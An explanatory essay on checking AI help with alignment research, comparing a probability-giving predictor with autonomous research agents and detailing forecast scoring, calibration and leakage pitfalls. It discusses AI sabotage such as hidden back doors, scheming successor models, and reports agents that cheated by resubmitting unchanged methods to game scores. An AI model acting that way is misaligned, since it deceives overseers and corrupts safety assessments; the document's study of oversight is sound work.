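# Checking an AI's forecasts versus checking an AI's finished research

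## What each kind of AI hands over to be checked

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a particular system does. Much of it helps people decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Two proposals would use AI to speed up this research. In the first, an AI forecaster gives people probabilities, and people continue to do the research. In the second, AI agents do the research and people review it. In both cases, people have to decide how far to rely on what the AI produced, but they would be checking very different things, probabilities in the first and finished research in the second.

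The main reason to accept such help is lack of time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that AI labour may greatly speed up the development of more capable AI. If safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, they will probably not finish in time unless companies hold development back, and he worries that it will be hard to get companies to hold back much. He aims for an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He reasons that this AI would be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it would help with the remaining work.

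The worry is that flawed research could make a dangerous system look safe. Carlsmith points out that when AI-assisted work on a more capable model goes wrong, the training run fails and the developers try again. A flaw in the argument that a dangerous system is safe may leave no second attempt. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn of sabotage, in which an untrusted agent "may fool us" into building something that serves its own goals, for example by proposing code with back doors that people cannot detect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the problem remains without sabotage, because agents with no hidden aims could still produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". So even very good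 evidence that an AI means well does not show that its work is right.

### The predictor plan

A predictor is an AI that is given a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It takes no actions. The most developed proposal for one is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would first rewrite the predictor's training sources. A claim X found in an article becomes "this author claimed X", with the source and date attached. Only things like direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as observed facts. The predictor then learns to approximate a posterior, the probability that follows from a starting belief and a body of evidence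 by Bayes' rule. The rewriting lets a user ask how likely X is to be true, rather than how likely people are to assert it.

The system can answer a question quickly or slowly. In the fast mode, the predictor, a neural network, returns a number directly. In the slow mode, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question, the predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over several such sets of statements. These statements can accompany the number as an explanation. Ordinary code between the predictor and the user can withhold an answer and return a "no prediction" marker instead.

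LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes formal claims about the chance that training yields a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. It lists one-off honest mistakes among the things its argument doesn't cover, so someone who accepts the whole safety argument still has to check whether a particular probability, such as 0.9, is right.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a cycle for doing research with such a system. The system starts from existing data and assigns probabilities to several competing theories. Another component, trained for this purpose, proposes experiments that would reduce the uncertainty between them, and another copy of the system screens the proposals for danger. People run or simulate an experiment, add the result to the data, and repeat the cycle. In its full form, the plan therefore produces proposals as well as probabilities.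 The paper would use the system in particular to study whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent with assured safety and, if so, how.

All of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the preparation step but doesn't give a finished algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will initially be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems, with help for research coming later.

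### The research-agent plan

A research agent plans research, writes and runs code, and reports its findings by itself. Bowkis and colleagues sketch how a developer might rely on such agents over several generations of AI. Many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on alignment techniques for its successor, Agent N+1. The end product is an overall safety assessment, which draws on many pieces of research to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

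The chain works only if the first AI is not scheming and each step in capability is small enough for one generation to cope with the next. When assessing Agent N+1, the developer also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

People do a smaller share of the work over time. At first, they set the research directions and put together the safety assessment, while agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor models. Later, agents come up with the research approaches and the measures of success, and increasingly write the assessment too. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

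Part of the early stage already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's opinion) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper on it, trained a small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring.

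For every fault, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents, because the humans had only one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The larger limit is the choice of problems. Chen and colleagues picked faults that have public benchmarks, so that they could use a score instead of a reviewer's opinion, but many questions in alignment can't be scored this way.

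### What lands on the desk

A research agent hands over a lot of material with its finished research. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each method came with a paper, the code, the trained model, and scores on three to five safety benchmarks and on tests of general ability. The paper described the method's motivation, training objective, data construction and training settings, and cited at least five references. There was also the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, which can include failed runs and ideas that the paper never mentions. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 trajectories and threw out the 2.4% that contained cheating. In some of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would produce a better score.

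| | Predictor | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | A probability for one statement | A paper with many claims |
| Support | Sometimes a list of intermediate statements | Code, data, trained models, scores |
| Record of the work | Nothing beyond that list | The trajectory, including abandoned attempts |
| When it fails openly | "No prediction" | A rejected or disqualified method |

The volume of agents' research matters because it costs so little. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. They note that the agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

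A probability is quick to read, but it contains no steps to check. Someone who thinks that 0.9 is too high cannot point to an error in the reasoning unless the forecast came with an explanation. In finished research, a checker with enough time and expertise can find the error. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking at its authors' reputation and the peer review. A paper with its code and trajectory allows some of both, but a checker who has only a probability must rely mostly on the process, especially the predictor's record on other questions.

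### Which tasks people can grade, and which questions settle

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how well people can grade them. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. *Fuzzy* tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. *Hard-to-supervise* tasks are the problem, because they lack clear criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged the idea. In alignment, the two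 main examples Bowkis and colleagues give are judging what a measurable proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about the property people care about, and combining many related findings into one safety assessment.

That classification is about grading work. Whether anyone can score a forecast depends on when, if ever, the answer becomes known. Questions fall into three classes on this basis.

Some settle soon. "What will this model score on an existing honesty evaluation?" is one, since somebody can run the evaluation and compare.

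Other questions are answered too late to help with a decision, or only through a disaster. "Will the next agent scheme once we deploy it?" has a definite answer, but the direct way to get it is to deploy the agent where it could do serious harm and watch, which is the risk the question was meant to guard against. Whether a question belongs in this group depends on when the decision must be made. A question that takes a year of observation to answer will be answered too late for a team that must decide next month.

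The remaining questions never get a definite answer. Bowkis and colleagues give an example: how relevant is an experiment on a model organism (a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it) for determining whether the next agent is scheming? Even if a disaster revealed that the agent was scheming, people could still disagree about how much weight a reassuring experiment had deserved, because sound evidence sometimes points the wrong way.

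A conceptual question is one that no available outcome, experiment or formal proof settles. Whether the experiment is relevant will always be a conceptual question. Whether the next agent will scheme is one while the decision is open, because the outcome that would answer it is not yet available. Carlsmith says people evaluate work on such questions by "just thinking about it", and he regards humanity's record there, in philosophy or futurism for instance, as much weaker than its record in the sciences.

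The two classifications can differ within a single piece of work. An agent may write flawless code, which is a crisp task, for an experiment whose relevance to deployment nobody can establish.

### A running example

Suppose a company trains a new model and it passes a set of honesty tests. Some of the tests check for what Chen and colleagues list as deception, "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". The team now asks whether the model would also be honest where no test is possible, such as when it runs systems in which a false report could do great damage and nobody could find out in time.

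The team's question contains one of each class. The team can find out within days whether the model would pass another test of the same kind. They will find out too late whether it will deceive its operators in that untested position. They will never find out how much evidence passing the tests provides about the untested position, and the decision to release depends largely on that.

A predictor might give the team a probability of 0.93 for the statement "this model would report truthfully in such a position", perhaps with a few intermediate statements about how the model's honesty carries over from one setting to another. Research agents might give the team a forty-page report concluding that the honesty carries over, along with new tests, code, results and several hundred pages of trajectory. (Both examples are invented.) Nobody can look up whether either conclusion is true.

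### Oversight burden

Oversight burden is the human effort needed before people can rely on an AI's output. It has four parts:

1. setting up checks;
2. checking each output;
3. judging what no check settles;
4. doing the work that the AI leaves undone.

Most of the setup work stays the same however much is checked. For the honesty example, someone has to write the tests, confirm that they measure honesty, and keep some of them out of the AI's reach. Chen and colleagues validated every benchmark before including it and used the operating system to block access to the held-out ones. For a predictor, someone has to collect questions whose answers will soon be known, so that people can compare its probabilities with what happened.

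The time needed to check an AI's output grows with the amount of output. A forecast of 0.93 takes a moment to read, any intermediate statements take a few minutes more, and a research report takes days. At one hour per trajectory and $150 an hour, having a person read all 1,601 trajectories in the study by Chen and colleagues would have cost about $240,000. AI monitors can do part of the reading, and Chen and colleagues used one to examine each method's code before it ran. But people then have to establish that the monitor works, which adds to the setup work.

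Under both plans, someone has to judge how much the honesty tests reveal about the untested position, or decide to accept the AI's view of it. A forecasting AI gives that person a number and a track record on other questions, while a research AI gives them a written argument. They may find either one more persuasive than it should be.

The work an AI leaves undone is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the AI's output. A team with only a predictor still has to think of the question, run any further experiments that seem warranted by the predicted probability, and write the safety assessment. Research agents leave less for people to do. Chen and colleagues see their results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents found.

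## Scoring forecasts against what happened

People can test a predictor on settled questions, which are questions whose answers have become known, by comparing a long list of its probabilities with what happened. The comparison shows how reliable the predictor was over the whole list, but not whether any one answer, such as the 0.93 in the honesty example, is right.

### The procedure

For the team in that example, the check would go like this:

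1. Write the questions, with a rule for settling each one. "Will the model be honest in March?" is useless, because people could argue about the answer afterwards. "Will the model give more than 20 false answers on this 400-item test, by this script's count, when we run it on 1 March?" leaves much less to argue about.
2. Record the predictor's probabilities somewhere nobody can change them.
3. Wait for the answers, or run the experiments that produce them.
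4. Settle each question by its rule and score the probabilities.
5. Compare the score with a baseline, meaning the score that some other forecaster gets on the same questions.

Rules for settling forecasts are harder to write than they seem. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a proposed change to a machine-learning program would alter its score. Such a question has a definite answer only if different programmers carrying out the same idea get about the same result. To test this, they had two models each implement the same 66 ideas. In 58 cases the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Some of the other ideas were vague, for instance about which extra data to use, so the two models effectively ran different experiments. In other cases one implementation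 failed, for example because a model set its own time limit and stopped before training had finished. Whoever settles such a question has to decide which run counts, and should do so before seeing the forecast.

Recording the probabilities in advance also requires keeping forecasters from copying each other. In a spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, the forecasting website Metaculus hid its human experts' forecasts from the AI systems.

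A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Almost anyone can get a near-perfect score on whether a magnitude-9 earthquake will strike tomorrow. The simplest baseline is a forecaster who always states how often events of this kind happen. Where people bet on the question, the market price is a tougher baseline. A team of human experts is usually the most expensive one.

### Two scores

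The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens, since (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Under this score, a forecaster does best by stating its real probability. Suppose that probability is p and the forecaster states q instead. The score it should expect is

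p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some natural-looking scores don't reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. If the penalty were the distance between the probability and the outcome, rather than its square, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Training or selecting predictors on that score would encourage false certainty.

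The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

| Stated probability of an event that then fails to happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score can never exceed 1, so raising a wrong forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely worsens the score. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. People who use it therefore often keep probabilities slightly away from 0% and 100%.

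### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things given 80%, about 80% happen. Discrimination is how far a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. To measure them separately, a checker sorts the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability and splits the score into three parts:

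Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them.

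Suppose two forecasters predict the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. The first gives every event a 30% chance. The second gives an 80% chance to 30 of the events, of which 24 happen, and a 10% chance to the other 70, of which 6 happen. The second forecaster's squared errors add up to 4.8 on the first group and 5.5 on the other, for a total of 10.3.

| | Always says 30% | Says 80% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
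| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.1071 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.103 |

Both forecasters are almost perfectly calibrated, since even the events the second one put at 10% happened 8.6% of the time. But only the second is informative. Suppose the events are failures on 100 honesty tests. A team with the first forecaster would not know which tests to investigate. With the second, it could start with the 30 tests rated most likely to fail and find 24 of the 30 failures there. A well-calibrated predictor may therefore not be useful, so a checker should ask about its discrimination as well.

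The split also explains why people can't compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. If only 1 event in 100 happens, a forecaster who always says 1% scores 0.0099. That looks about ten times better than the informative forecaster's 0.103, even though always saying 1% doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Suppose a predictor has said 90% many times, and a checker wants to know whether the true frequency might be only 80%. The checker accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a predictor whose 90% is accurate, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose true frequency is 80%. With the usual normal approximation, the number of settled forecasts needed is

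((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 69.

1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and 80%. The checker would reject the predictor's 90% forecasts if 58 or fewer of the 69 events happened.

Those 69 forecasts test only one stated probability. Testing the 70% and 20% answers too would take dozens more for each. Finer distinctions require many more, and by the same formula, telling a true 99% from a true 98% takes about 790 settled forecasts.

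The formula also assumes that the forecasts are independent, so that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. This is doubtful for questions about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts consulted for the post suggest that, because AI abilities tend to rise together, it may be fairer to count all those misses as one big miss than to see a deeper problem in them. By the same argument, fifty correct forecasts that all depended on the same trend continuing are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

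Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 1,000 times, a checker needs about 3,000 outcomes with no cases, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. If one case occurs, the checker needs about 4,700 outcomes in total.

How long it takes to check a forecast of a rare event depends on what counts as one outcome. If a forecast says that one conversation in 1,000 will contain a certain kind of false answer, a company with many users could collect 3,000 conversations quickly, provided that someone can recognise the false answers. If it says that a newly released model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing catastrophic damage, confirming the figure would take 3,000 releases without a disaster, or three centuries at ten releases a year. A good record on ordinary questions wouldn't replace this evidence, because a predictor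 can be accurate when it forecasts an 80% chance and far off when it forecasts 0.1%.

The choice of score matters here too. If the true chance of a harm is 1 in 100 and a predictor estimates 1 in 1,000, the harm looks ten times rarer than it is, but the expected Brier score worsens by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998. The expected logarithmic score worsens by a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. The logarithmic score is therefore better for checking forecasts of rare harms, although checking them would still take a great many outcomes.

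### How AI forecasters score now

The evidence so far comes mostly from systems built around ordinary language models, many of which search the news before answering. None of these systems follows LawZero's design, so their results show what AI forecasters can do in general rather than how well a Scientist AI would forecast.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, and takes "market" questions from prediction platforms. The market questions more often need judgement about one-off events. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the scoring scale as running from 0% to 100%, where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. The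 scale also adjusts for how hard the questions were.

In spring 2026 the superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI on market questions. These are equivalent to Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the lead was large.

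By July the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had mostly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi AI scored above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time a named system had done so. Over all questions, the institute could not tell whether Cassi's system or the superforecasters were more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about four times in ten (p = 0.41). On dataset questions alone, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

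The human baseline is the weak point because the Forecasting Research Institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the 2026 questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 AI systems, or bots, on 297 questions about events that would settle between January and May. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combined their forecasts into a team forecast, and compared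 it with the Pros' team forecast on those 99.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores since 2024. Zero means the bots and the Pros were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
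| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots clearly caught up with the Pros at some point between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but 99 questions are too few to establish whether the two are now level. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may still have a small lead. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins on the rest.

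In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, according to Wilson. A team made up of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. The near-tie therefore applies only to a small group of bots with a proven record, and a buyer who picked an AI forecaster at random should expect much worse results.

On 5 September 2026 an AI bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. But the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over years.

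Safety teams would often ask harder kinds of question, such as conditional questions about what will happen if someone does something first. An example is "How likely is serious deception if we release the model without extra monitoring?" According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. The experts consulted for the article thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

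Working out what an action would cause is even harder, because no one can rerun real events with a different action. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Forecasts of AI progress may also be weak. Earlier in 2026, forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year.

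### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Most tournament questions are about elections, prices and companies. A predictor that helps with alignment research would need to forecast experimental results, and a few recent studies test something close to this.

Bansal and colleagues started from eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and took a middling solution to each. Three AI models proposed changes, half of them meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The models then wrote the code for each change and trained the modified solution, which showed how the change affected the score. After dropping failed runs, Bansal and colleagues had 269 ideas with known outcomes. They gave five leading models the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the changed code, and asked each to predict the new score.

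These predictions are sizes rather than probabilities, so Bansal and colleagues used two similar measures in place of the Brier score. R² ranges from 0 to 1 and shows how well a model separates better ideas from worse ones. The slope shows whether the predicted changes are the right size, and is ideally 1.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right about the direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
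| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Every model underestimated the large changes. Where a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a good average would have been little help to a user deciding how far to trust it on the next task.

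Even so, the forecasts are useful for deciding what to try first. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest should beat the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea does. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help people choose experiments but can't yet replace running them.

Models seem to forecast experiments better when they are given the results of similar ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings, covering several stages of building and running language models. Giving a model the results of earlier experiments in a setting improved its ranking of new ones by 0.27 on Spearman's scale, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. In some comparisons, this helped more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for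 longer. A laboratory that keeps good records of its experiments may therefore get better forecasts from the same model.

An easier test is to predict which of two ideas will work better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained small models to pick the winner. Training raised one model's accuracy from 20% to 77%. The fairer baseline is the 50% that random guessing would give, so the real improvement is smaller than these figures suggest.

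In all such tests, it is hard to find questions whose answers the model hasn't already read. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) took most of its pairs from published conference papers, but also tested its system on 35 new, unpublished ideas for which researchers had run the experiments.

None of these studies covers alignment experiments, such as testing whether a training method makes a model less deceptive. But people can run many of those experiments, so a team could build a record of forecasts and results for them in the same way.

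### The hours people put in

People do most of the work in this kind of check before they can use the predictor's answers. They write the questions and the settlement rules, arrange a baseline, and sort out the questions that went wrong. They do this work once, so the effort per answer falls as more answers rely on the record.

In a made-up example, one person needs 45 minutes to write and settle a question, so a record of 300 questions takes 225 hours. If the team then uses 10,000 of the predictor's answers, that is about 80 seconds of work per answer. If it uses only 50, that is four and a half hours per answer, and a person might have done better to research those 50 questions directly.

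Automation can reduce the hours of human work. ForecastBench generates its dataset questions from templates, and its software collects new questions and settles old ones every night. A script can settle honesty tests by doing the counting. In the Kaggle study, AI models wrote and ran the experiments, so the cost was mainly computing. That cost can be large. The experiments behind *Language Models as AI Research World Models* used more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 66 hours per record.

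The human baseline is harder to make cheap. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A team can use the base rate if it only wants to know whether its predictor beats simple guessing, but it has to pay for some of its own specialists' time if it wants to know whether to prefer the predictor to them.

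The record also goes out of date. A new version of the predictor may behave differently, so people have to test it again. They can reuse old questions only if the new version hasn't learned the answers, which is harder to guarantee once the results are public. A record on one kind of question is also evidence only about forecasts of that kind, so a team that moves from forecasting honesty tests to forecasting training methods has to write new questions and wait for the answers.

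## How a forecaster can pass the test and still mislead

A good score can make a forecaster look more reliable than it is. The test questions may reveal their answers, the score may reward something other than knowledge, or people may use the forecaster on questions unlike those in the test.

### Answers the predictor already had

Waiting for answers is the slowest part of scoring forecasts, so researchers often ask an AI about events that have already happened and try to limit it to what people knew beforehand. This method, called backtesting, works only if the answers haven't reached the AI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to it.

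A language model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. Developers state a cutoff date for the data, but the date is only a rough guide. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that the model remembered the meeting, because newspapers had already discussed a possible November visit and it might have guessed. A model's release date is a safer limit, because developers rarely change the weights after release.

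A checker can also test for memory directly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements, describes a probe that gives the model only a date and asks for the outcome. A model that answers correctly without any evidence is probably remembering. Another probe compares versions of one model with known training cutoffs, to see whether each does better on events before its own. Both probes need many outcomes, and one year of economic data had too few to show whether a model remembered particular quarters.

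Search results leak answers too. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a page from 2019 may carry a sidebar of today's news. Even when pages are dated correctly, their ranking can mislead because search engines use what people cared about later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with Covid-19. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't undo the ranking. Searching an archive from the right period with an old or very simple search method is more reliable, although the forecaster will find less.

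A forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that it can already be graded. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that this question can be graded can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. According to Paleka and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024 needed no forecasting for this kind of reason, as did at least 10% of those in a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues.

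Questions written from news reports have a similar fault. One, from a set by Dai and colleagues, asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this set and gave it no articles. It answered up to 80% of later four-choice questions correctly, against 25% for guessing. A checker can run the same test on any set of questions. If an old, weak model does well, the wording is probably giving away the answers.

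The honesty team can avoid most of these leaks by asking about experiments that nobody has run yet. On live questions about public events, an AI can still copy other forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that looks up the market price on a ForecastBench question and repeats it will match the human crowd without any skill of its own. They suggest showing the AI the market price and scoring only its improvement on it.

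### Questions that settle quickly

Developers now release models sooner after the cutoff date, which leaves less time for backtesting each new model. The remaining questions are mostly about the next few weeks or months, and a model that answers those well may not forecast well over years.

Scoring only the questions that have already settled can also distort the score. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 2036, and 20 of the events happen in the first year. If the checker scores the forecasts after that year, only those 20 questions have answers, all of them "yes". A forecaster that gave 95% to all 100 events would look almost perfect, even if none of the other 80 ever happens. The checker should therefore use only questions that will settle during the test period whether or not the event happens. Reporting scores separately for short and long forecasts also helps.

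### Many questions with one cause

When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can do well by guessing that event correctly. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether a series of other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each coin in the series is 50%. The table shows the average logarithmic score, where lower is better.

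| Forecast for every coin | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% heads | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 33% heads | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 50% heads | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster does best on average, but in either case one of the gamblers beats it. A team that tests many predictors and picks the one with the best score will therefore tend to pick a lucky gambler, even though the scoring rule is proper.

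A forecaster that won by gambling may be exposed when it does much worse in the next test. Checkers can look for this by testing over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each, so that no single event decides all the results. A gambler with an even chance of guessing right each time has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row.

The honesty team has the same problem if it asks 300 questions about one model, because many of the answers may depend on whether one training method worked. If the questions fall into ten groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 31 independent questions, by a standard correction from survey statistics.

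### Errors in the answers

People and software sometimes settle questions wrongly. Paleka and colleagues worked out how this affects the logarithmic score in a simple case, where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of the recorded answers is wrong. If 2% are wrong, a forecaster scores best by keeping every forecast between about 4% and 96%, even when its own estimate is more extreme. This seriously distorts forecasts of rare harms, because the useful forecasts are often well below 4%. The checker can re-examine answers that contradict a confident forecast, but should also recheck a random sample of the others, or the corrections will all favour the forecaster.

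### Calibration without knowledge

Even with perfect questions and answers, calibration is a weaker measure of forecasting skill than it seems. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time. This forecaster therefore looks worse calibrated, although its Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

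A forecaster who states a probability for some event every day, and then sees whether it happened, will be calibrated in the long run if they know the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the event can also be calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes, as long as the forecasts are partly random.

This is possible because calibration compares averages. The forecaster sees each result, so it can offset past errors with later forecasts until the averages match, even if no single forecast is informative. The randomness protects it against the worst case. If its forecasts followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster chooses randomly after the outcome is fixed.

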